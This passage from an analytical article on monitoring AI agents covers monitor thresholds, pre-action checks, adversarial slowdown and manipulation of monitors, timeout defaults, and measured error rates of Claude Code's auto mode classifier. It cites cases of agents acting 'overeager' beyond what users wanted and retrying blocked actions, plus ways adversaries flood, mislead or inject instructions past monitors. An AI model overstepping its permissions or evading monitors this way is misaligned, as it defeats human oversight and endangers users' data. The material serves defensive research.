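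CRC Monitor, by Mona Schirmer, Metod Jazbec and colleagues, ignores the score history and compares only the latest score with a threshold. It sets the threshold by conformal risk control (CRC), which uses labelled examples to keep an error rate below a set limit. The researchers add a margin to the measured false-alarm rate, then choose the threshold that catches the most bad outputs within the limit. The article *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports the comparison with e-valuator in the table. The false-alarm limit was 20% on the mathematics and FineHarm tests.

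| Test | Caught, latest score | Caught, whole history | Average point of alarm, latest score | Average point of alarm, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way | 40% of the way |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful conversations, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

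The simpler rule did about as well on three of the four tests. One likely reason is that the verifier can read the earlier text, so its latest score may already reflect the history. On the Anthropic conversations, the simpler rule missed many more cases. It raised alarms earlier there, but this is weak evidence that it is faster, because a monitor that catches only the most blatant cases will tend to catch them early.

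A 20% limit on false alarms would also be too loose for most agents, since the monitor could stop one good run in five. And an alarm a third of the way through a run comes too late if the agent deleted a folder in the first tenth. A developer would need to measure how often the alarm comes before the first irreversible action.

### Which classifiers can be interrupted

An interruptible classifier needs a usable verdict at every moment, calibrated confidence, and verdicts that don't get worse with time. A streaming probe comes close to meeting the first condition because it produces a score after every token. A cascade can too, if the system keeps the probe's verdict while the second stage runs. The developer would still have to test that verdict, because it covers the cases that the probe sent to the second stage as suspicious or uncertain.

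Calibration is less certain. Anthropic set its thresholds to produce a chosen refusal rate, so a score of 10% doesn't necessarily mean a 10% chance of harm. CRC Monitor limits false alarms but doesn't estimate the probability of harm in a given case. E-valuator is the most promising for calibration because it estimates the probability of failure from the scores at every step. But its guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate, so a developer would have to check those probabilities separately.

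The third condition shows how a streaming classifier differs from an anytime algorithm. The classifier's verdict can improve when the agent produces more evidence, but not when the classifier spends more computation on the same evidence. If a blocking monitor holds a delete command for ten seconds, the agent writes nothing more and the probe's score stays the same. A streaming classifier therefore suits asynchronous monitoring, where each new step brings information. A blocking monitor needs a second stage that can use the wait to look something up. More evidence doesn't guarantee a better verdict, because if the monitor stops at the first alarm, a later score can't withdraw a false alarm.

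### Doing the work before the action

A monitor can do some of its work before the agent proposes an action. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model first translates an organisation's policy into formal rules, and people check and correct them. One rule allows an airline agent to cancel a reservation only after an earlier call has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. For the shared folder, a similar rule could require a successful ownership lookup before any deletion.

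For each task, the agent writes a plan, and a program verifier checks whether every path through it obeys the rules. If the plan fails, the agent gets up to eight retries and then proceeds with the best partly verified plan. As the agent acts, a monitor checks each proposed call against the rules and the earlier calls, and blocks any violation. This check needs no language model, and He and colleagues report that it adds negligible overhead. After a call is blocked, the plan helps the agent find another way to finish the task.

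Soteria had no rule violations in 207 tasks with four models. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. Opus had 11 violations both with no guardrail and with one that used a language model to judge each action. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 for one model and from 27 to 24 for another, and the check before each call removed the rest.

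The perfect score means that the agents broke none of the rules in the formal list, the same list that the monitor enforces. While auditing their results, He et al. found that some rules were missing and others were encoded wrongly, and a harmful action that no rule covers would still pass. Strict rules can also prevent useful work. On a set of longer computer tasks, Opus completed 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. When it had no guardrail, however, it completed only 11.6% of the tasks without breaking a rule.

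On the airline tasks, Opus cost $0.80 per task with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail, because the system made a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On the longer tasks, which needed only one plan, Opus cost $0.43 with Soteria and $0.97 without. A monitor that has little time at the moment of action may therefore also save money, but only if the agent can plan most of its work in advance.

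*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to predict a violation several steps ahead. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and estimates from past runs how often one situation leads to another. The monitor then calculates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. The calculation takes about 430 milliseconds, but the system can do it for every situation in advance and look up the answer in 5 to 50 milliseconds.

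In simulated driving, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no alarms on safe runs. That would be long enough for a ten-second check. In other scenarios at the same threshold, it warned only 0.01 to 0.77 seconds ahead, and the monitor took about 0.1 seconds to run in this setting. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a stricter threshold at which the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run.

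In tests with a simulated household agent, the results depended heavily on what the system did with a warning. Without monitoring, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping the agent at each warning cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but it also cut completed tasks to 10.4%. When the system used the same threshold but added the warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent reconsider, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks.

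Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, but their formal guarantee would require between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the setting and the method. The prediction also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past. For an agent working on files, those facts would have to include who owns each folder, or the model could not predict a harmful deletion.

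## When an adversary chooses what the monitor sees

A performance profile averages over the actions a developer tested. An adversary who can put text in front of the monitor, for example in a web page the agent reads or a script it runs, can search for the few inputs that the monitor judges wrongly or very slowly and use only those. Even if the average is accurate for ordinary work, it can be almost useless for predicting how the monitor will handle these inputs.

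Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, reports that an optimised attack lowered one classifier's harm score for harmful prompts from 0.95 to below 0.05. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, still flagged 37 of the 49 inputs that fooled the first. But when an attacker with full access to two closely related classifiers targeted them together, both missed 6 of the 13 prompts that they had originally rated unsafe. Two monitors whose errors are independent on ordinary inputs may therefore fail together on inputs chosen to defeat them.

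### When the search slows down

An adversary can also slow the review without impairing the monitor's judgement. In the simple profile, this raises τ in the formula for the best stopping time, t* = τ ln(L/(cτ)). The table shows the effect of raising τ while the expected harm L stays at 20 and the penalty for delay c stays at 0.1 per second.

| τ | Best stopping time | Harmful actions missed | Expected loss |
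|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 18 s | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 13 s | 36 s | 6.5% | 4.9 |
| 40 s | 64 s | 20% | 10.4 |
| 74 s | 74 s | 37% | 14.8 |
| 150 s | 43 s | 75% | 19.3 |
| 200 s | 0 s | 100% | 20.0 |

As τ increases, the best stopping time rises to about 74 seconds and then falls, reaching zero at τ = 200. At that point, the first second of review would reduce the expected harm by 0.1, which equals the penalty for a second of delay. Starting the review has no net benefit, so the monitor releases the action by default. The formula correctly gives the best release time, but an adversary can exploit it by making the review too slow to be worth starting.

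These figures also hold only if the monitor detects the change in τ and adjusts its time limit. If it keeps the 18-second limit that was best at τ = 5, it misses 69% of harmful actions at τ = 50, while the miss rate measured on the developer's test set is still 2.5%.

Immediately blocking every action had an expected loss of 4.9 in this example, and deliberating has a higher expected loss once τ exceeds about 13 seconds. A monitor that is allowed to block should therefore block slower cases immediately, which keeps its expected loss at or below 4.9 per action however slow the adversary makes the review.

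This protects against harm but lets an adversary halt a team's agent without getting it to attempt anything harmful. The adversary only has to put enough material that slows the monitor into the files the agent handles. The figure of 4.9 also assumes a penalty of 5 for each false block, which may be fair for an occasional retry but is too low if the agent is blocked all afternoon.

### Release or block when time runs out

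Suppose 105 of every 10,000 actions exceed the monitor's deadline, 5 of them hostile and 100 harmless. Releasing them all causes 5 misses, and blocking them all causes 100 false blocks. Blocking is better if a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a false block. In the running example, a miss has a weight of 1,000 and a false block has a weight of 5, a ratio of 200, so blocking is clearly right.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a design that checks for confidential data in what developers send to coding agents, makes the same choice. It blocks if its classifier gives no answer within ten seconds, if the answer is unreadable, or if the service is down. The stated reason is that a missed leak exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. This argument is good when timeouts are rare, but a flood of slow inputs can make them common.

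Suppose one server reviews 10,000 ordinary actions a day at 5 seconds each, which takes 50,000 of the day's 86,400 seconds. An adversary then adds 500 inputs that take 74 seconds each. This increases the number of actions by only 5%, but the new inputs need 37,000 seconds and the server has only 36,400 left. Ordinary actions now wait in the queue, and some pass their deadline before the monitor starts reviewing them. The table includes an assumed 2,000 harmless actions that time out in this way.

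| Situation | Hostile timeouts | Harmless timeouts | Loss if released | Loss if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5 | 100 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Flood | 5 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Flood, with 50 more harmful actions | 55 | 2,000 | 55,000 | 10,000 |

During the flood, blocking is better only if a miss does more harm than 400 false blocks. A miss still does only as much harm as 200, so releasing now looks better. But an operator who switches to releasing gives the adversary a reason to send more harmful actions, and with 50 more of them, releasing becomes by far the worse choice. The number of hostile timeouts depends on the default, so an operator can't count them under one default and use the figure to justify the other. It is safer to keep blocking dangerous actions and treat the flood as a shortage of capacity.

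### No fast check is always right

A monitor that was always right and always fast would avoid the timeout problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no such monitor can exist if agents may submit any program they like. In the simplest version, a gatekeeper reads a program and decides whether it may run, and the only rule is that the program must never perform one forbidden operation.

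Without a time limit, running a program for long enough will expose any violation, but no procedure can recognize every safe program. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers above 2 in order and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, but it could still perform the forbidden operation later.

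A time limit makes safety decidable. If the rule covers only the first T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for T steps and see what it does. The theorem concerns whether a cleverer check could always be right in much less time. The proof supposes that it could and derives a contradiction:

1. Take a checker that is always right and finishes well before T steps.
2. Write a program that runs a copy of this checker on the program's own code, with the same limit T.
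3. If the checker's verdict is "permitted", the program performs the forbidden operation. If the verdict is "forbidden", the program stops without doing anything.
4. Because the verdict came early, the program has time to act on it within T steps, so the verdict is wrong either way.

A checker that is always correct must therefore spend nearly the whole limit on this program, apart from a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. The program can be short, since its length grows only with the number of digits in T. So in the worst case, an infallible check before execution is not much faster than running the program in a sandbox. Any faster check must give a wrong answer or no answer on some program.

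Pérez-Acle also tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to contradict it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time, while the other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit, were always wrong.

Simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are adversarial, not typical. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden operation within the first few steps. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. The programs were random sequences of simple instructions, so the percentages don't carry over to scripts that agents write. But the simulations show how a developer could test a monitor on millions of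 ordinary programs, find no errors, and still have no protection against a program written to defeat it.

Longer tests did not remove every error. Another rule required a program to publish the same output regardless of a secret's value. Some programs obeyed it but published the output at different speeds in the two runs, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped. Up to 0.37% of compliant programs failed for this reason, even in the longest tests.

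Pérez-Acle proposes certifying only a machine-checkable subset of the safe programs. The subset must include every program the gatekeeper is required to allow and exclude every forbidden one, but it may leave out other safe programs. The verifier for operating system kernel extensions works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe. For the shared volume, a developer could automatically release deletions of files the agent created in the same session and send all other deletions to a slower review.

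However, the gatekeeper refuses or delays some harmless work. Among very small models of programs, the simplest checkable list admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state models but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. More careful methods did better, classifying 98.2% of 483,641 short programs as safe or unsafe without a mistake.

The theorem matters when a command runs a script, because a script can contain any computation. It doesn't apply to a single command with a small, known set of effects, and it doesn't limit a monitor's average speed. A language model that reads a script quickly is already fallible, and the theorem shows that no improvement to a fast monitor will change that. When an unfamiliar script could do serious damage, sandboxing or refusing it is more useful than improving the monitor.

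### Does more reasoning resist manipulation?

An adversary may also try to persuade the monitor that a harmful action is harmless, and a monitor that reasons for longer might be harder to persuade. The early evidence comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, in which Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much they reasoned. When the models had an unambiguous rule to follow, such as to ignore any instructions inside a marked passage, the attacks usually succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The same happened with instructions planted in web pages.

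Attackers requesting harmful information still succeeded after a few attempts at every level of reasoning. They could usually word a request so that answering it didn't clearly break the policy. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it doesn't fill the gaps in a vague one. A monitor told to block the deletion of any folder that another team owns would probably benefit more from extra time than one told to prevent damaging deletions.

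Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people attack o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between showed no clear trend. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time against the lowest level and 19% against the highest. This added resistance would deter someone typing each attempt by hand more than someone whose program makes thousands.

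Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with limits between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. They made each model answer when it reached its limit and prompted it to keep reasoning if it finished early. With a 100-token limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions planted in its input, compared with about 75% at 16,000 tokens. For directly harmful requests, longer reasoning again made little difference.

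The method resembles a harness interrupting a monitor and forcing a verdict. The results suggest that a model stopped early may be much easier to manipulate, although the experiment tested models doing their own tasks, not judging an agent's actions. Even with 160 times as many tokens, QwQ-32B followed about a quarter of the planted instructions.

Longer reasoning became a disadvantage when Wu and colleagues assumed that the adversary could read it. They counted a failure if unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Longer reasoning gives such content more chances to appear. If each token had a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, the chance would be 1% over 100 tokens but 80% over 16,000. How much this matters depends on whether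 the adversary gains anything from the reasoning itself. This risk is a good reason to keep a monitor's reasoning from the agent. It is also a good reason to give the monitor read-only tools, because a tool call made during the reasoning takes effect before any verdict.

Extra time also seems to help a monitor more when it is already hard to fool. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation added more robustness to models that were more robust at the start, and that even light training on attacked data increased this gain. A developer whose monitor fails on manipulated inputs should therefore probably train it on such inputs before giving it more time to deliberate.

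A higher reasoning budget helped on average, but unusually long runs were more likely to have gone wrong. At all but the lowest level, attacks on o1 models succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unproductive loops of thought.

### Keeping a slowed monitor in service

A guard model has to return a correct verdict within a predictable time. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that an adversary can lengthen the reasoning of many guard models until the service fails.

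One response is to have another model watch the reasoning and stop it when it goes wrong. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks each step of a model's reasoning while the model continues. They tested it against two attacks that lengthen the reasoning. The table gives reasoning tokens as a multiple of the normal number.

| Model and attack | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
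|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OverThink | 3.39 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Deadlock | 33.86 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, OverThink | 29.74 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Deadlock | 16.85 | 4.69 |

In the case with the greatest inflation, the running time fell from 428 seconds to under 4. The monitor wrongly interrupted only about 1% of 193 correct chains of reasoning. But a multiple of 0.11 means that the monitor stopped the model long before it would normally have finished. If that model were a safety judge, it would have no verdict and the timeout default would apply, so the method saves computation but doesn't improve the decision.

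The text a monitor reads can also add to the delay. The monitor waited for a break in the text before checking each step, but in one runaway case no break came, so it had to read the whole passage at once. The total time rose from 42 to 50 seconds. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest checking after a fixed number of tokens instead.

A hard cap is simpler. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends limiting the tokens or forcing the reasoning to end. In the flood example, a cap of 10 seconds per review would cut the time spent on the 500 slow inputs from 37,000 seconds to 5,000, and the server could keep up. Limiting the input also helps. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a guard for agents in production, limits how much text its model can receive, which bounds the length of the longest review. The harness must then treat anything that doesn't fit as unreviewed, not as harmless.

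A cap that forces the monitor to stop reasoning and answer always produces an answer, but that answer may be easy to manipulate, as with QwQ-32B at 100 tokens. A cap that only limits tokens may produce no answer. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), which studied text generation rather than monitoring, a reasoning model limited to 1,536 tokens returned nothing in 42 of 234 attempts because it had used all its tokens on reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, the failure rate fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%.

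Leong found the same problem in models asked to rate the safety of a prompt. With a limit of 16 tokens, three reasoning models gave no valid score in 100 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to score half of the harmless prompts and about 117 to score half of the attacks. With a limit between those figures, a developer testing on harmless prompts would get mostly valid scores, but most attacks would get none. The experiment doesn't show whether o3 needed more tokens because of the attacks themselves or because their text was longer or more harmful. Either way, a limit that works for harmless prompts can be too low for attacks.

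The failure was also hard to notice. Leong's software recorded an empty answer as the highest risk score, so for a while several models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. If it had recorded the lowest score instead, they would have appeared to rate every prompt as safe. The log therefore needs a separate label for missing verdicts, and developers have to set the cap using hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones.

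Unusually long deliberation is a useful warning sign. In the timeout example, 5 of the 105 late actions (4.8%) are hostile. If 2% of all actions are harmful, a timeout more than doubles the probability of harm. Even 2% is above the 0.5% at which release stops being worthwhile. The content of the reasoning can add to this evidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that loops, drift from the goal and premature conclusions together made up at most 1.7% of errors in ordinary mathematical reasoning. Under the Deadlock attack, loops alone made up 69.6%.

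The length of a monitor's reasoning won't reveal every attack, though. Most of the attacks that Zaremba and colleagues tried didn't noticeably change how long the model reasoned, and one made it reason less. They point out that a monitor could also flag unusually short reasoning. A review may also be long only because the script is long, so it's better to use length as a reason to send an action to a stricter check than as a reason to reject it.

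Reserved capacity keeps one source of slow inputs from delaying everybody else. If the operator in the flood example limits each customer to a tenth of the server's time, the flood can take at most 8,640 seconds a day. The server finishes about 117 of the 500 slow inputs, and the timeout default applies to the rest. This works less well if the adversary's text reaches many customers' agents, for instance through a popular web page. *Persona Guardrail* can add computing workers separately from the servers that receive requests, but if an operator adds workers for every flood, the adversary can still raise the operator's bill.

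Random review makes it harder for an adversary to plan around the monitor. If a slower, independent check examines 5% of actions at random, the rate of OpenAI's random reviews, an adversary who sends 14 harmful actions has about an even chance of having at least one examined. With 59 harmful actions, the chance is 95%. A single harmful deletion has a 95% chance of escaping review, so random review is much better at detecting a series of harmful actions than at preventing one irreversible act. The operator should review a fixed share of actions rather than a fixed number, because otherwise an adversary could lower the chance that any one action is reviewed by sending many more. A fixed share means more reviews during an attack, which is when the operator most needs a reliable estimate of the miss rate.

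Withholding untrusted text from the monitor removes many opportunities to mislead or slow it. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, strips the results of tool calls from what its classifier reads. But this also removes evidence, and when a command runs a script, the missing text may be the only sign of danger. For the shared folder, an ordinary program could look up the owner's account number and the date of the last change and pass on only those two values. The monitor would get the facts it needs without reading anything an adversary wrote in the files. This wouldn't work for a script, because its effects depend on its text, so somebody has to read it, run it in a sandbox or refuse it.

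## Systems in use: checks that hold each action

Auto mode, the blocking monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, lets most actions through without any deliberation. It generates a single token for each of the others and writes out its reasoning only for the few that look dangerous. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026, and most interactive sessions now start in it, according to the *permission modes* page of Claude Code's documentation. Anthropic has published error rates with and without the written reasoning, so readers can work out the gains and losses from the extra deliberation.

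### No tokens, one token or written reasoning

Fixed rules settle most actions. Reading or searching files changes nothing, and version control can usually reverse an edit inside the project folder, so neither goes to the classifier, the language model that judges actions. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Some users have given Claude Code broad standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python command. Auto mode suspends these because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would skip review.

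The classifier first outputs yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it processes the same input again and generates written reasoning before a final verdict. If it clears the action, Claude Code runs it, so the second stage can't catch a harmful action that the first one cleared, as is true of any such cascade.

With caching, the second stage needs much less computation. A language model has to process its whole input before it writes anything, and in a long session this may be most of the work. The provider can store the result and reuse it for another request that begins with the same text. Auto mode's two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so if the transcript is 20,000 tokens and the final instruction is 100, the second stage only has to process those 100 new tokens and write its reasoning. In the cascade formula, this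 lowers c2 and leaves c1 unchanged.

The saving depends on giving both stages the same input. The second stage therefore has no new evidence, unlike its counterpart in Anthropic's cascade for weapons-related requests, and must rely on reasoning more about the same input.

### What the classifier may read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's prose, which might mislead it, or the results of the calls, which may contain an adversary's text. When Anthropic added the prose and results in tests, the classifier got worse at judging real cases in which Claude had overstepped, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

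Withholding the results from the classifier also makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing evidence without showing the classifier any untrusted text. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself runs a standard status check and reports to the classifier whether any such work exists. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Developers can attach their own notes to tool results for the classifier, so an operator could state who owns each folder on a shared volume.

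The default rules would probably stop the deletion of the shared folder even without that note. They require the classifier to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and a request to free some space doesn't name the folder. The classifier only has to check whether the agent created the files and whether the user named them, not who owns the folder. The transcript usually contains enough information to check both.

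### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted and an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
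|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also releases about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the data leaks that the first stage had caught.

The 17% miss rate reflects only nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The 11% is even less certain because it corresponds to only five or six actions.

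Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are. The table applies the rates for real calls and overeager actions to a million reviewed actions. The last column gives the break-even point, the number of false blocks that would do as much harm as one miss.

| Share of actions that are harmful | False blocks avoided | Extra misses | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
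| 1 in 10,000 | 81,000 | 10 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,900 | 104 | 780 |
| 1 in 100 | 80,200 | 1,040 | 77 |

If one action in a thousand is harmful, the second stage is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 780 false blocks, even ignoring the time and compute it uses. If 2% of actions are harmful, that break-even point falls to 38. The running example assumes a 2% rate and a miss 200 times as bad as a false block, so the first stage's verdict should be final. With a ratio of 200, the second stage helps only if fewer than about 0.4% of actions are harmful.

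These figures are rough. The false-block rate and the miss rate come from different datasets, and nobody knows whether the 52 cases are typical of the harmful actions in ordinary traffic. Even if exactly one action in a thousand is harmful, the uncertainty in the 11% alone allows a break-even point anywhere between about 400 and 2,000. The calculation also gives every miss the same weight, although losing a production database is far worse than losing a scratch file. Anthropic partly allows for this with a category of actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, including sending code or secrets outside the organisation.

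The written reasoning probably helps the classifier distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, as well as making it more lenient. If the first stage's scores for harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width, a common textbook assumption, then raising its threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions would make it miss about 41% of harmful ones. The two stages together miss 17%. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few harmful cases.

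In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised overwriting the repository's history, but the classifier may treat the remark as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. More reasoning may not help much either, because the user's words often don't make clear whether they consented. Asking the user would settle it, but would interrupt them.

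The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, with more context, so its current error rates may differ from those in the table.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. Even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 harmless reviewed actions would have two false blocks on average and, if the errors were independent, about an 87% chance of at least one. If every block ended the session, few long tasks would finish. With deny-and-continue, a false block usually leads to one retry.

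The second stage allows an agent to work for hours without interrupting anyone. Saving retries alone would be a weaker reason to use it, since one miss could easily do more harm than 780 retries. But after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. With the first stage alone, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

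The errors are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their infrastructure. If nothing identifies a storage bucket as the company's, the classifier may block every upload to it. False blocks would then be concentrated in fewer sessions than the 87% figure implies, with many in each. A note saying that the company owns the bucket would prevent all of those blocks.

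Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the payroll company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure alone can't show that, because it doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones.

The limits also restrict how many times an agent can attempt a harmful action. If an agent tried three versions of the same action and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is 43%. With ten versions it is 84%. The outcomes for different versions are probably correlated, so the true figures should be lower, but the classifier's miss rate for a single action still understates the risk from a persistent agent.

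In March, Claude Code ended any unattended run that reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This keeps a cluster of false blocks from ending a long job, but it removes the hard stop from unattended sessions. However, auto mode denies any action for which the check returns no verdict.

### How human approvers compare

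Auto mode replaces a person who approves each action, so the harmful actions it misses should be compared with those the person would miss. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

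Other figures in the August post are better evidence of approval fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Users rejected 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

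Anthropic tested human attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

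| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Human approvers in effect act as monitors, but they grow less attentive and miss more as they review more actions. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

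Adding a tired human to auto mode would have helped very little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Falling back to the user after repeated blocks may not help much either, because the testers approved 85% of the commands that auto mode had blocked. A user who sees a prompt only after three blocks may look at it more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

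Anthropic designed the study and reported it in a post announcing its product's new default, so independent replication would be valuable. The samples are large enough that chance can't explain the gap, but the conditions may have favoured auto mode. The testers had no code of their own to lose. The dangerous command had nothing to do with their work, so the study mostly measured whether they read the prompt. Auto mode typically errs by misjudging what the user has agreed to, which users know better than any classifier. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still advises users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

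Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may work on riskier systems. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary ones.

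Two outside firms tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

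In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without any checks, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness.

### Running the command before judging it

A command that looks harmless can run a harmful script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another, with different build instructions, it deletes the source code and its history. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell these two cases apart.

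The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the network disabled. A language model then reads a short report of what the command changed, which protected files it read and where it tried to connect. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

Wu, Chen and colleagues compared Caper with auto mode on 682 tasks that could go wrong in various ways, and on 102 in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of the 102 was paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Both monitors used the same OpenAI model, not the one Anthropic uses, and supervised the same agent inside Claude Code.

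| Monitor | Tasks harmed (682 varied tasks) | Tasks harmed (102 with hidden harm) | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Without approval, the same agent caused harm in 19.7% of the varied tasks and 71.6% of those with hidden harm. It ran outside Claude Code in that test, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference. Another model without approval caused harm in 52.7% of the varied tasks, so the choice of agent mattered more there than any monitor. That model caused harm in 91.2% of the tasks with hidden harm, but on those tasks Caper made a much larger difference than the choice of agent.

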